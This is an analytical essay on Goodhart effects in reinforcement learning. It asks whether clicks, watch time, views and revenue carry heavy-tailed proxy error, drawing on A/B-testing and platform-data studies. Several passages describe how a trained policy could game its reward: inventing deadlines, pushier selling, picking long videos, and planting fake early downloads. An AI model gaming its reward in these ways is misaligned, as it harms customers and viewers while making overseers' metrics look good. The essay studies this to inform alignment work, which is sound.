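The theorems of Kwa and colleagues make assumptions about the tail of the error X under the base policy, but nobody records these errors. People who call real-world outcomes heavy-tailed usually have in mind quantities that are recorded, such as what a shop's customers spent or what each product sold. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post that preceded the paper, predicts in one sentence that rewards from open-ended settings will have heavier tails, especially those tied to real-world events. Whether that is right depends on which of four distributions one means.

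| Distribution | One data point in the shop |
|---|---|
| The metric across users | What one customer spent |
| Totals across items | What one product sold in a month |
| The expected metric across actions | Average spending after one particular reply, over all the ways the customer might respond |
| The expected error across actions | That same average minus the reply's true value |

The theorems concern how expected error is distributed across actions. In their result for language models, Kwa and colleagues assign each finished text its average reward and require these averages to be heavy-tailed when the base policy writes the texts. Averaging removes any randomness that comes after the text is complete. Strictly, the theorem is about the average proxy reward, and the error must be heavy-tailed because they also assume that V is light-tailed. The blog post leaves random environments, such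 as a customer's answers, to possible later work. For a single reply the extension is simple, because a policy's average reward is the sum, over replies, of each reply's probability times its average reward.

The base policy matters because it determines how much KL divergence a change in behavior adds. Suppose a trained assistant invents a deadline in one conversation out of 100. If the base assistant already did so once in 1,000 conversations, the KL divergence is 0.014 nats. If it did so once in a trillion, the divergence is 0.22 nats. The error on the same set of replies can therefore be heavy-tailed under one base policy and light-tailed under another. This means sales logs from human staff or a rival's chatbot are samples from the wrong distribution.

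The error also depends on the units of V. Suppose each pound of sales does exactly 50p of good. Then X is half of U and has as heavy a tail as sales, even though the owners should maximize sales. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post in the same series, deals with this by rescaling U so that each unit of V adds one unit to U. This works in theory, but a company can't work out X without knowing how much its metric rises for each unit of V.

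### What the other three distributions reveal

Spending across customers gives evidence in one direction only. Let Y be the raw reward from one conversation under the base policy, and suppose it has a light tail, so that E[e^(sY)] is finite for some positive s. By Jensen's inequality, for every reply a,

e^(s · E[Y | a]) ≤ E[e^(sY) | a].

Averaging both sides over replies shows that the reply averages have a light tail too. Light-tailed raw data therefore rule out a heavy tail in the expected metric. They don't quite rule one out in the error, since a reply can lead to an ordinary sale and still have a hugely negative V. If the raw data are heavy-tailed, the expected metric may or may not be. Suppose order sizes are Pareto with α = 1.5, average spending is £3 per conversation, and no reply can change any customer's chance of buying by more than a tenth. Every reply's average then lies between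 £2.70 and £3.30, although single orders have infinite variance.

The distribution of totals across items matters directly only when the system's action is to make or publish an item. If a program makes videos and is rewarded for their views, its reward has this distribution, including the variation due to luck. A recommender shows one video to one person and is rewarded for how much that person watches, regardless of how many views the video has elsewhere.

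For most other purposes, heavy-tailed totals matter because they make estimates noisy. In *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data*, Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues studied 699 randomized trials of changes to Amazon's supply chain. Each trial covered between tens of thousands and several million products. Even at that size, methods that reduce large values estimated the average effect more accurately than plain averages did, despite introducing bias. *Towards Optimal Estimators for Randomized Control Trials* (2026), which uses 556 Amazon trials, caps extreme values for the same reason. In both cases, a heavy tail across units makes each trial's result hard to measure, but this doesn't show whether the results themselves are heavy-tailed across trials.

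A/B tests come closest to showing the expected metric across actions, because each product change is an action and the test averages over many users. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) treats each change as a draw from a joint distribution of two true effects, one on a short-term proxy and one on the long-term outcome the company cares about. If the long-term outcome stands for V, this is nearly the distribution the theorems require, except that engineers, not a base policy, propose the changes.

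However, researchers usually assume the shape of that distribution. The estimation step in *Choosing a Proxy Metric* relies on normality. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, a Netflix paper, Chou (2026) also assumes the true effects are normal, calls this "a workhorse model in the literature", and tries heavier tails only in simulation. This assumption may be harmless for choosing between metrics, but it can't help establish whether the tails are heavy, because it rules out heavy tails from the start.

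### Luck and exploitable error

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 ends in an order for £50,000. These orders add £0.50 to the average reward. About 10% of batches of 10,000 conversations contain one, which raises the batch average by £5. If no reply affects the chance of such an order, every reply's average includes the same £0.50, and the policy cannot gain anything from these orders. If some reply raises the chance to one in 1,000, that reply's average goes up by £49.50, and any part of this increase that does not reflect true value is error that the policy can exploit.

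When an office manager orders 500 kettles, the luck is in which customer wrote in, because nearly any civil reply would have led to the same order. The fair comparison is therefore between replies to the same message, and *Best-of-Tails* suits this purpose because it estimates tails separately for each prompt. The comparison changes if the system can also choose whom it talks to, for example by writing the advertisements or deciding who waits in the queue. The policy can then seek out office managers, so differences between customers become differences between its actions.

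Luck can still distort training. Common training methods push the policy towards each sampled reply in proportion to its reward minus an average. If ordinary rewards have a standard deviation of £30, the random parts of 10,000 such pushes add up to roughly £30 × √10,000 = £3,000, while the one huge order contributes £50,000. The update then mostly pushes the assistant towards what it said in that conversation. Over many batches these pushes cancel, because each reply receives such luck in proportion to how often the assistant gives it. But one large push can change what the assistant says before other pushes cancel it.

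Such batches are also more common than a normal approximation would predict from the mean and variance of these orders. They turn up about once in ten batches, rather than about once in 450. *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* (Wierman) gives the general comparison between light and heavy tails. For batches of 10,000 samples with a standard deviation of σ, the error in the average that only one batch in 10,000 exceeds is about 0.03σ for a light tail and can be as large as σ for a heavy one, ignoring constants.

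More data remove luck and leave exploitable error where it was. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues express this in a formula for how well a measured proxy effect tracks the true long-term effect:

correlation with measured proxy = correlation with true proxy effect / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects).

The noise variance is inversely proportional to the sample size. If the true effects have a correlation of 0.8 and the noise is as large as the variation in true proxy effects, the measured correlation is 0.57. With a hundred times as many users it rises to 0.796, and it cannot exceed 0.8 however many users are added. Chou similarly concludes that as an experiment grows, the best weight on the proxy falls towards zero, so the decision comes to depend only on the real goal, such as whether subscribers stay.

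Measuring effects on rare outcomes takes an enormous amount of data, though. Najmi's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* measures the difficulty by the coefficient of variation c, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, c is √((1 − p)/p), which gives 4.4 for something that happens in 5% of sessions and 316 for something that happens once in 100,000. With the usual error rates, detecting a fractional change f takes about 21c²/f² observations in each arm of a test. The shop would need about 210 million conversations per arm to find out whether a new style of reply makes the £50,000 order 10% more likely. The training algorithm can't reliably learn an effect that small either, which provides some protection. A reply that made the order a thousand times as likely would be detectable in far fewer conversations.

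### Three routes from outcome to reward

Designers can reward the result of a single interaction, reward the sum of results over time or across an audience, or train a reward model to predict the result. The same outcome can have a different tail under each method.

A reward taken from a single interaction has the full tail of that interaction's outcome, including the part due to luck. Monetary outcomes are often products of several quantities, such as the number of items and the price of each, and multiplication easily creates heavy tails. Wierman shows this for two independent exponential quantities. Their product exceeds x whenever both exceed √x, so with rate 1 the probability is at least e^(−2√x). At x = 100 this lower bound is about one in 500 million, whereas a single exponential quantity exceeds 100 with probability e^(−100). If replies shift quantity and price independently, expected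 spending can be heavy-tailed across replies even though each shift is light-tailed.

Addition is gentler as long as the pieces are independent and light-tailed, because their sum then looks more and more normal. Totals over time break this condition, since today's visit affects whether there is a visit tomorrow. Suppose each visit leads to another with probability r. The expected number of visits is 1/(1 − r), so moving r from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it from 10 to 100. If different actions produce values of r spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of actions with an expected total above x is

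P(1/(1 − r) > x) = P(1 − r < 1/x) = 1/x,

which is a Pareto tail with α = 1. Every single visit is a yes-or-no event with the lightest possible tail, and the total has an infinite mean. The same formula covers audiences in which each viewer brings in r further viewers on average.

This argument depends on values of r extending all the way to 1. One reply is unlikely to set a customer's habits that firmly, though a whole style of product might. Even then, the heavy tail could be in V, since customers may return a hundred times because the shop serves them well. In practice, designers also count visits over a fixed period, which limits the total to 365 for a year of daily visits.

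A reward model splits the error in two:

X = (predicted outcome − actual average outcome) + (actual average outcome − V).

If designers fit the reward model by least squares, it estimates averages, which removes much of the luck from the reward. But if the data contain one £50,000 order, a flexible model may score similar conversations too highly every time. A policy that trains directly on sales gets a correction when the next customer hears the same reply and spends £30. A frozen reward model never provides that correction, so the policy can exploit the error. A reply under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests that errors might stay smaller than true value if the reward model is as capable as the policy and keeps learning from new data.

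The model's output scale also matters. A model that predicts the probability of a click cannot output more than 1. If a model predicts the logarithm of spending with a normal error, and its designers convert the output back to pounds, the converted prediction has a lognormal error, which is heavy-tailed. With a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm, a prediction three standard deviations too high is about 20 times the true value in pounds.

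Zhang and colleagues tested a change of scale by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on a small reward model's scores, each raised to the power of 6, 8 or 10 with its sign kept. This preserves the ranking of replies, but the eighth power turns a normal tail into one like e^(−x^(1/4)). Under a KL penalty, the small reward model's reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the scores of a stronger reward model, used as a stand-in for true quality, rose and then collapsed. Two reward models that rank replies identically can therefore give different results under the same penalty.

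### How wide a bounded reward must be

A click is 0 or 1, and hours of use per day cannot exceed 24, so neither metric can have a strictly heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues write that a bounded reward function can prevent catastrophic Goodhart, which is correct in the limit. If the error cannot exceed a ceiling B, a policy that raises the average error by G must produce large errors in at least a fraction G/B of cases. It cannot make them rarer than that by making them larger.

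The reassuring theorem does not apply to a bounded reward, however. It assumes that V has no upper limit and that X is independent of V. Under those assumptions their sum, U, has no upper limit either, so a bounded U must violate at least one of them.

The error can still be heavy-tailed in the effective sense, but only if its range is wide enough, and a calculation shows how wide. Suppose the error is Pareto with α = 2 and a minimum of 1, so its average is about 2, and every value above B is recorded as B. The base policy then reaches the ceiling with probability 1/B². Suppose another policy raises the average by 10, five times its old level, just by reaching the ceiling more often.

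| Ceiling, as a multiple of the average error | How often the policy must reach it | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 2.6 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.61 |
| 500 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 500,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 |

For an exponential error with the same average, the same rise takes at least 3.2 nats wherever the ceiling is. So when the ceiling is ten times the average, the Pareto shape makes little difference. When it is 50 times the average, the Pareto error needs about a fifth as many nats as the exponential, and at 500 times about a fortieth. The bounded reward begins to behave as the theorems describe when the ceiling is somewhere between 50 and 500 times the average, at least for a penalty that would hold the policy to a few tenths of a nat.

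The average reward gives a rough scale for placing common signals on this table. If 2% of impressions lead to a click, a guaranteed click is worth 50 times the average. If people watch for an average of 30 minutes a day, the longest possible day is 48 times the average. Both signals are near the table's lower edge, and they can act as heavy-tailed only if the expected error across actions follows a power law up to the ceiling. Revenue has the range to act as heavy-tailed. In the shop, where average spending is £3, the £15,000 kettle order is 5,000 times the average, and larger orders are possible.

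### Two signatures in past cases

Since the expected error across actions is rarely recorded, past failures have to serve as indirect evidence. A large total error usually comes from one large error if the tails are heavy, and from several moderate errors if they are light. Suppose two independent errors add up to 100. If each error's density falls like e^(−√x), the joint density is proportional to e^(−14.1) for an even split and e^(−10) for a split of 100 and 0, so the lopsided split is about 60 times as likely. If the errors are standard normal, the corresponding values are e^(−2,500) and e^(−5,000), so the even split is far more likely. For tails like e^(−x^c), *When is Goodhart catastrophic* puts the change between these patterns at c = 1, the exponential distribution.

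Wierman illustrates the same contrast with a class of 50 students. If their heights add up to 300 feet, many of them are probably a little over six feet tall. If their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one student is probably a celebrity.

Under a KL penalty, the most efficient way to raise a proxy reward depends on how heavy-tailed the error is. For a normal error, every percentile rises by the same amount, so the top 1% of cases supplies 1% of the gain. In the earlier Pareto construction with a threshold of 1,000, the top 1% supplies about 99% of the gain. Gains that come from a few extreme actions therefore suggest heavy-tailed error, while a broad, moderate shift suggests ordinary error correlated with the proxy.

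For this test, the gain has to be concentrated across actions, not across users. If 1% of users account for 40% of all watching and a product change makes everyone watch 2% more, those users supply 40% of the gain even though the change affected everyone alike. The concentration also has to recur when the system repeats the action, since otherwise a single lucky order could be mistaken for an exploit. Concentration disappears when nothing limits the exploit. In the experiment with the word "the", the exploit took over the text, so only the size of the reward indicated a heavy tail.

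With some information about V, a further check is possible. Cunningham (2024), in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, points out that when noise has a fatter tail than the signal, better readings are good news only up to a point. An A/B test that shows a gain of 2%, give or take 1%, is persuasive, whereas one that shows 50%, give or take 1%, probably has a mistake in its setup. He also gives a formula that needs only the density f of the observed total. If V is normal with variance σ² and independent of the error, then

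E[V | U = x] = E[V] − σ² · (slope of ln f at x).

For a Pareto tail with α = 2, the slope of ln f is −3/x, so with σ = 1 a reply that scores 100 has an expected V only 0.03 above average, and one that scores 1,000 has an expected V 0.003 above average. Wherever ln f curves upward, a higher score means a lower expected V. This calculation, like the theorems, makes the strong assumption of independence, so a fall in measured V among the top scores is better evidence than a fall computed from f.

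A broad shift can still be harmful. An assistant that becomes slightly pushier with every customer may sell 5% more without any unusual orders, so inspecting the largest rewards will reveal nothing wrong. If the pushiness harms customers more than the extra purchases benefit them, true value falls below its level under the base policy, which heavy-tailed error independent of V cannot cause.

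## How clicks, views and watch time are distributed

Many online services earn money from attention, so the outcomes they record most often are clicks, views and watch time. How these metrics are distributed depends mostly on whether a service totals them per showing, per person or per item. People have limited time, so the maximum for one showing or one person is seldom far above the average. The total for one item has almost no limit, because millions of people can watch the same video.

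| Signal | Upper limit | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| One click | 1 | Yes or no |
| Click rate of an item | 100% | Skewed, with a hard stop |
| Watch time per view | The video's length, unless replays count | Many values near zero, several peaks, a long right side |
| Clicks per user | How fast a person can click | Skewed by a few heavy users |
| Watch time per user | 24 hours a day | Skewed, with a hard stop |
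| Views, likes or shares of an item | The platform's whole audience, several times over | Close to a lognormal or a power law |

### Clicks and click rates

A single click is 0 or 1, and an item's click rate is an average of such values, so neither can have a strictly heavy tail. But rates measured from only a few showings vary more than the true rates. If every new item has a true rate of 2% and is shown ten times, about 18% of the items will get at least one click, and so a measured rate of 10% or more. A system that picked the items with the highest measured rates would be picking items that were merely lucky, but showing them more would soon correct the error.

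*Beyond Normality* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study with co-authors at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, lists click-through rate among the metrics that are not normally distributed, but gives no figures for it. Clicks are disappearing on short-video platforms because each video starts to play as soon as it appears, so these platforms use watch time instead.

### Watch time per view

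Most views are very short. In KuaiRec, a public data set, about 80% of watch times are 10 seconds or less, according to *Generative Regression Based Watch Time Prediction for Short-Video Recommendation* (2024). In the data used in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), 21% of interactions had no watch time, while some lasted longer than the video.

Engineers usually model this shape as a mixture. Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction*, describe a model for a large short-video platform, which they tested on 282 million interactions. It first estimates the probability p that the user skips the video. Watch time after a skip follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, and otherwise a blend of normal distributions, whose peaks represent partial views, complete views and replays. The expected watch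 time is then

p/λ + (1 − p) · Σ wₖμₖ,

where μₖ is the centre of the k-th normal distribution and wₖ its weight.

Every component of this mixture is light-tailed, but that is weak evidence about the tail of watch times. Gulevskaia and colleagues judged the model mainly by how well it ranks videos and predicts whether a view will pass a given length. Neither test depends much on the most extreme views. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* suggests a lognormal or a Weibull for the positive watch times, and the lognormal is heavy-tailed. The fitted shape can also be an artifact of the fitting procedure. Gulevskaia and colleagues reproduced an earlier mixture model from *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (2025). Their reproduction sometimes collapsed into a plain exponential, and it ranked videos less accurately than an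 ordinary regression.

Light-tailed components can also add up to a heavy tail when λ varies from view to view. If λ has a gamma distribution with shape a, then over all views together

P(watch time > y) = (b / (b + y))^a,

where b sets the scale. This is a Pareto-like tail with index a, made entirely of exponentials.

If replays don't count, watch time can't exceed the length of the video, which cuts off any such tail. How much this helps depends on how long the platform's videos are. In *SILC* (2026), which uses TikTok histories donated by 100 people, 75% of videos last less than a minute. Lengths vary much more on YouTube. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025) drew random samples of YouTube videos for *One Platform, Four Languages*. The English videos had a median length of 119 seconds and a mean of 635 seconds, and 12% ran longer than 20 minutes.

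Because of this range, a recommender can easily raise its reward by choosing longer videos. Suppose the average view lasts 10 seconds. A viewer who falls asleep during a two-hour video adds 7,200 seconds, or 720 times the average, without getting anything from the video. But if one viewer in 50 falls asleep, sleep adds only 144 seconds to the video's expected watch time, about 14 times the average. With a ceiling that low, there was little difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed error in the earlier calculation.

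### Totals per user

The donors in *SILC* saw 332 videos a day on average. Someone who skipped to a new video every three seconds for 16 hours would see 19,200, or 58 times as many. Clicks per person have a similar ceiling, although automated accounts can exceed it. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* shows that heavy users can still bias the results of short A/B tests considerably, because a test that runs for a few days includes nearly everyone who visits daily but few of those who visit once a month.

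Gong and colleagues measured the skewness and kurtosis of two per-user totals. Kurtosis reflects how much the extreme values contribute. They were mainly concerned with the t-test, the standard check of whether two averages differ, which relies on the averages being close to normally distributed. They derived how many users a test needs for its false alarm rate in each direction to be within about one percentage point of the intended 2.5%.

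| Total per user | Skewness | Kurtosis | Users needed, from skewness alone | Users needed, from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, for comparison | 0 | 3 | – | – |
| Exponential distribution, for comparison | 2 | 9 | – | – |
| Time spent broadcasting live | 5.09 | 41.9 | 15,022 | 9,361 |
| Videos published | 14.94 | 490.7 | 51,094 | 35,042 |

Publishing is concentrated, as 5 to 10% of users upload 60 to 70% of the videos. Even so, tens of thousands of users are enough for a test, which is small for a large platform. Gong and colleagues also write that many metrics need hundreds of millions of users, but their examples are the diamonds (a virtual currency) that users receive and the number of fans who follow a streamer. A user's own time limits how much that user can broadcast or publish, while gifts and followers come from other people and so behave more like the views of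 an item.

All these figures assume groups of unequal size. When one group has five times as many users as the other, the requirement from skewness alone is about 229 times the square of the skewness, so a requirement of 100 million implies a skewness of about 660. If the groups are the same size and have the same distribution, the skewness term cancels.

The method also requires a finite fourth moment, and the sharper version a finite sixth, which for a Pareto tail means an α above 4 or 6 respectively. Spending per customer at eBay would fail both conditions. Wang and Burke (2019) estimated its α at between 1 and 2 in *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data*. With an α that low, the skewness computed from n users grows roughly like √n. The required number of users then grows in proportion to the number used to estimate it, so no test is ever large enough. Some of the requirements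 in the hundreds of millions may be that high for the same reason, and would rise further if computed from more data.

A light-tailed distribution can have both large skewness and large kurtosis, so neither establishes a heavy tail. The gamma distribution, for example, is light-tailed and has a kurtosis of 3 plus 1.5 times its skewness squared. For a skewness of 5.09, that gives 41.9, which matches the kurtosis of live broadcasting time. Broadcasting time may not follow a gamma distribution, but a light tail can produce both numbers. The kurtosis for videos published is 490.7, which lies between the values for a gamma distribution (338) and a lognormal (roughly 1,130) with the same skewness.

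### Views, likes and shares per item

Counts per item are far more extreme. Researchers long had to study YouTube through searches and crawls, which favour popular videos. In one crawl, reported in *Web Video in Numbers* (2017), the median video had 3,161 views. McGrady and colleagues avoided this bias by searching for random fragments of the codes that identify videos, and collected 246,381 videos in 2023 and 2024. The English-language videos had a median of 38 views and a mean of 7,644.

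The next table compares those English videos with a lognormal distribution that has the same median and a log standard deviation of 3.2. The last column gives the tail index implied by each row and the row above it.

| Views | Videos with more | Lognormal | Implied tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35.3% | 38.1% | – |
| 1,000 | 14.1% | 15.3% | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 3.7% | 4.1% | 0.59 |
| 100,000 | 0.86% | 0.69% | 0.63 |
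| 1,000,000 | 0.11% | 0.07% | 0.89 |

The last column rises, as it would for a lognormal, whereas for a pure power law it would be constant. The real tail is a little heavier than the lognormal one. The Hindi videos in the same study look more like a power law, with implied indices of 0.78, 0.68 and 0.67 in the last three rows. The bottom row is uncertain because it depends on about 37 English videos and 19 Hindi ones. Whichever distribution fits better, the tail is heavy over the whole observed range, and an index below 1 means that a few videos dominate the average. The top 0.1% of English videos have 54% of the views, and the top 0.1% of Hindi videos have 79%. *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023), a summary of *Dialing for Videos* (McGrady, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), reports that sixteen videos had more than half of all views in an earlier random sample.

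*Understanding the Characteristics of Internet Short Video Sharing* (2007) plotted the views of more than 100,000 YouTube videos against their rank. The plot was straight for about the first 2,000 videos and then fell away, so the paper concluded that views do not follow Zipf's law, the rank version of a power law. That conclusion seems to contradict the finding above, but the paper uses "tail" for the unpopular end of the plot. The upper tail, which matters for reward, is the straight part.

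Other platforms show similar concentration, but the shape of the distribution is less certain. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Ruths and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly all the posts still available from one hour in April 2024, more than five million. The mean was 2,533 views, while the most common value was around 100. The paper describes the counts of comments and shares as following a "typical exponential distribution", but this can only be loosely true. The whole-number version of an exponential with the same mean of 4.92 comments would leave 17% of posts without any, whereas 51.9% had none. *SILC* reports a Pareto curve for plays, likes, shares and comments, but its sample consists of videos that its donors had watched, which again favours popular videos.

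Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, examined eight data sets from X, YouTube and Gab, a loosely moderated social network. In almost all of them, the distributions of posts, likes and comments fit a power law better than an exponential. They compared only those two shapes, and lognormal data could easily have given the same result. More usefully, they represented each user by the median of that user's posts over five days. An occasional hit barely changes a median, so much of the inequality they found must lie between accounts, and a system that writes posts for one account cannot gain much from that part of the tail.

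The videos the base policy already chooses also matter. *How big is YouTube?*, written by a co-author of the random samples, notes that YouTube tends to recommend videos with at least 10,000 views. In the 2025 study, videos with over a million views received more than half of all English views. A recommender therefore starts from a very different distribution from that of random uploads.

### What produces the tails

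Repeated multiplication is the simplest cause of such a wide spread. Suppose that each day a video's audience is equally likely to grow by 79% or to shrink by 44%. Either change moves the natural logarithm of the audience by about the same amount, and after 30 days that logarithm is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3.2. Audience sizes are then roughly lognormal and about as spread out as on English YouTube, even though every video had the same chances.

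Differences in age can turn growth into a power law. If views grow like e^(gt) and the ages of videos are exponentially distributed with rate m, then

P(views > x) = P(age > ln(x)/g) = x^(−m/g).

Copying has a similar effect. In a model that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, each view goes to a new video with probability p and otherwise repeats a past view chosen at random. Videos therefore attract repeat views in proportion to the views they already have. Even though the model includes no differences in quality, view counts follow a power law with α = 1/(1 − p), which is 1.11 if one view in ten goes to a new video.

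Sharing can work as a chain in which each viewer brings in r others on average. The expected total number of viewers is still 1/(1 − r), as before, but posts with the same r end up with very different totals. If r is 0.99 and the number of people each viewer brings in follows a Poisson distribution, 37% of posts never get beyond their first viewer, while the largest totals follow a Pareto with α = ½ up to about 20,000. The tail is entirely due to chance, because all these posts have the same expected total of 100.

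In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) measured whether posts spread through one large broadcast or through many generations of sharing. In a billion cases on Twitter, they found every mixture of the two, but chains were typically short even for the most popular posts. They conclude that popularity depends largely on the size of the biggest single broadcast. If so, the tail of shares partly reflects the tail of follower counts, and a post's content matters less than who shares it.

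When a service ranks items by popularity, the items at the top get more clicks, and those clicks keep them there. Two equally good songs can end up with very different download counts because one of them got the first few downloads.

### How far popularity can part from quality

We see only one history of an ordinary market, so we can't tell how much of a hit's success was luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran several histories at once. They built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each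 song. All songs started with no downloads.

The experiments measured a song's quality by its market share among participants who saw no download counts. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random positions in a grid. In the second, participants in the social worlds saw the songs in one column, with the most downloaded song at the top.

In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight social worlds than among the independent participants. The ranked column made success more unequal than the grid had, and also less predictable, meaning that a song's market share differed more from one world to the next. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs' market shares were the hardest to predict.

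The experiment can't show a heavy tail, because with 48 songs no song can have more than 48 times the average share. It also measures quality by listeners' taste on first hearing, which may not be what designers want. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger outside the laboratory, where marketing, critics and conversation add to it, so the gap in real markets is probably wider.

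### Whether a system could learn to produce the gap

Most of the gap in Music Lab was luck, which training cannot exploit. If a program wrote songs and received downloads as its reward, its expected reward for a song would be the average over all the worlds the song might land in. Better songs had higher averages. The relationship was also convex, so a given increase in quality added more downloads near the top. The program would learn slowly because each result is so noisy, but on the whole it would learn to write better songs.

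A heavy tail in views also belongs partly to true value. If a video has N views and each is worth v on average to the person watching, its true value is vN. Give the proxy the same units by multiplying views by v̄, the average value of a view. The error is then

X = v̄N − vN = (v̄ − v) · N.

Both vN and X get their tails from N, so neither tail is clearly heavier. Whether choosing by views raises true value depends on how v, the value per view, changes as N grows. A video with a million views worth 1.2 each does more good than one with two million worth 0.3 each, but the proxy ranks the second higher. If the second video's views were worth 0.7 each, it would be better by both measures. Choosing by views raises true value as long as v falls more slowly than 1/N. True value falls below zero only if the most popular items do net harm, and the distribution of views doesn't show whether they do,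 however heavy its tail.

The answer changes when a system can influence the counts or the ranking. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up to Music Lab with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' displayed popularity so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not last for the market as a whole.

A simple model of copying shows why early interference is so effective. In the model, two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with probability equal to its current share of downloads. Either song's final share is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, with an expected value of 50%. Adding nine fake downloads to the first song at the start raises its expected final share to 10/11, or 91%. Adding them after a thousand real downloads, split evenly, would raise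 it by less than half a percentage point. Early fake downloads therefore turn a difference that was due to luck into a difference in expected reward between actions, even though the songs haven't changed.

Small advantages of this kind may already exist. Steel and colleagues found that TikTok posts published exactly on the minute averaged 3,899 views, against 2,502 for the rest, although people who schedule their posts may be better at attracting an audience. A program that publishes posts and is rewarded for their views could discover such tricks by trial and error. A recommender rewarded for each viewer's own response would gain less from them, because fake popularity mostly moves attention from one item to another.

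## How sales and revenue are distributed

Every click counts as 1, whereas a sale counts for as much as the customer spends. Most users spend nothing. *Beyond Basic A/B Testing* (Wei, Zelditch and colleagues, 2025), a paper from LinkedIn, describes business revenue as full of zeros with a heavy right tail, because purchases are rare and vary greatly in size. Unlike clicks and daily watch time, spending has no ceiling close to its average.

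### Heavy spenders in ShareChat's experiments

The Indian company ShareChat runs live streams where viewers buy virtual currency and give it to the performers. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (Pokharna, Jeunen and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 40 live experiments, each with over a million users, on ShareChat and its sister app Moj. The experiments tested changes to how the apps rank and recommend streams, and the main metric was how much each user spent on the currency. The top 0.01% of users, or 100 in a million, accounted for most of the variance in spending.

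Ordinary statistical methods did not always work in thousands of simulated A/A tests, which compare two groups of users who get the same product. The test statistic, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by its standard error, should follow a normal distribution. It did not when the tests used between 1% and 20% of the traffic, and the fit became satisfactory only at about 50%. False alarms were also too rare, occurring in 2–4% of tests instead of 5%.

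A single heavy spender can explain why there were fewer false alarms than expected. Suppose each group has n users, and one user in the first group spends an amount Z that dwarfs everyone else's spending. The group averages then differ by about Z/n, but the standard error is also about Z/n, because Z inflates the measured variance too. The ratio of the difference to the standard error therefore stays close to 1 however large Z is, well below the 1.96 needed for a false alarm. The same effect makes real improvements harder to detect. With 10% of the traffic, the smallest effect the tests could reliably detect was about 136% of the mean, so a change had to more than double average spending to be detected reliably.

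Pokharna and colleagues' remedy, post-stratification, sorts users by how much they spent in the 30 days before the experiment. One group contains the heavy spenders, another the other spenders, and a third the people who are new or spent nothing. Within each group, the method subtracts the part of each user's spending that earlier spending predicts, then compares users who got the change with users who didn't. The overall estimate is

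Σ wₛ · (effect in group s),

where wₛ is the group's share of all users on the platform. For the heavy spenders, w is about 0.0001.

| Metric | Fall in variance | Typical test statistic, relative to raw spending | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw spending | – | 1 | 1.0% |
| Adjusted for earlier spending only | 48% | 1.10 | 2.6% |
| Post-stratified, most extreme values capped | 99.3% | 1.35 | 6.1% |
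| Post-stratified, nothing capped | 99.7% | 1.36 | 6.1% |

The smallest detectable effect fell from 136% of the mean to about 10%. When the new metric showed an effect in the first week of an experiment, the second week agreed on its direction 91% of the time. (In separate simulations the metric gave no false alarms at all. Pokharna and colleagues take this as reassuring, but a well-calibrated test would give 5%, so the standard errors there were probably too large.)

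The test statistic grew by only about a third, which is surprisingly little. A 99.3% fall in variance makes the standard error about 12 times smaller, so the statistic would have grown about twelvefold if the measured effects had stayed the same. The measured effects therefore shrank to roughly a ninth of their former size. Much of what disappeared may have been noise, since a few heavy spenders can create a large difference between groups even when the change being tested does nothing. But Pokharna and colleagues say that some experiments had real effects among heavy spenders, and that the new metric gives these effects less weight.

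They call the metric "relatively insensitive to effects concentrated exclusively in whales" (the industry's word for the heaviest spenders). They advise against using it for features aimed at whales, and they show product teams the raw metric alongside it. In one experiment, the effect came entirely from heavy spenders, and post-stratification increased the variance.

This insensitivity is odd, because they also state that the method is unbiased. Suppose average spending is £2, half of which comes from the one user in 10,000 who spends £10,000. If a change makes these users spend 10% more, the average rises by £1,000 × 0.0001 = £0.10, and an unbiased estimate has to include that increase. The small weight also doesn't remove the heavy spenders' noise. They contribute w²σ²/m to the variance, where w is their weight, σ² is the variance of spending among them and m is their number in the experiment.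 If they have the same share of the experiment as of the platform, m = wn, where n is the total number of users in the experiment, and their contribution is wσ²/n, the same as in an ordinary average.

Post-stratification removes chance differences in how many heavy spenders land in each group. Those differences, together with what earlier spending predicts, may have made up nearly all the variance. Alternatively, heavy spenders may make up a larger share of these experiments than of the whole platform. The weights would then shrink their contribution, which would explain the insensitivity, but the metric would no longer measure average revenue among the people tested.

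### Spending per customer

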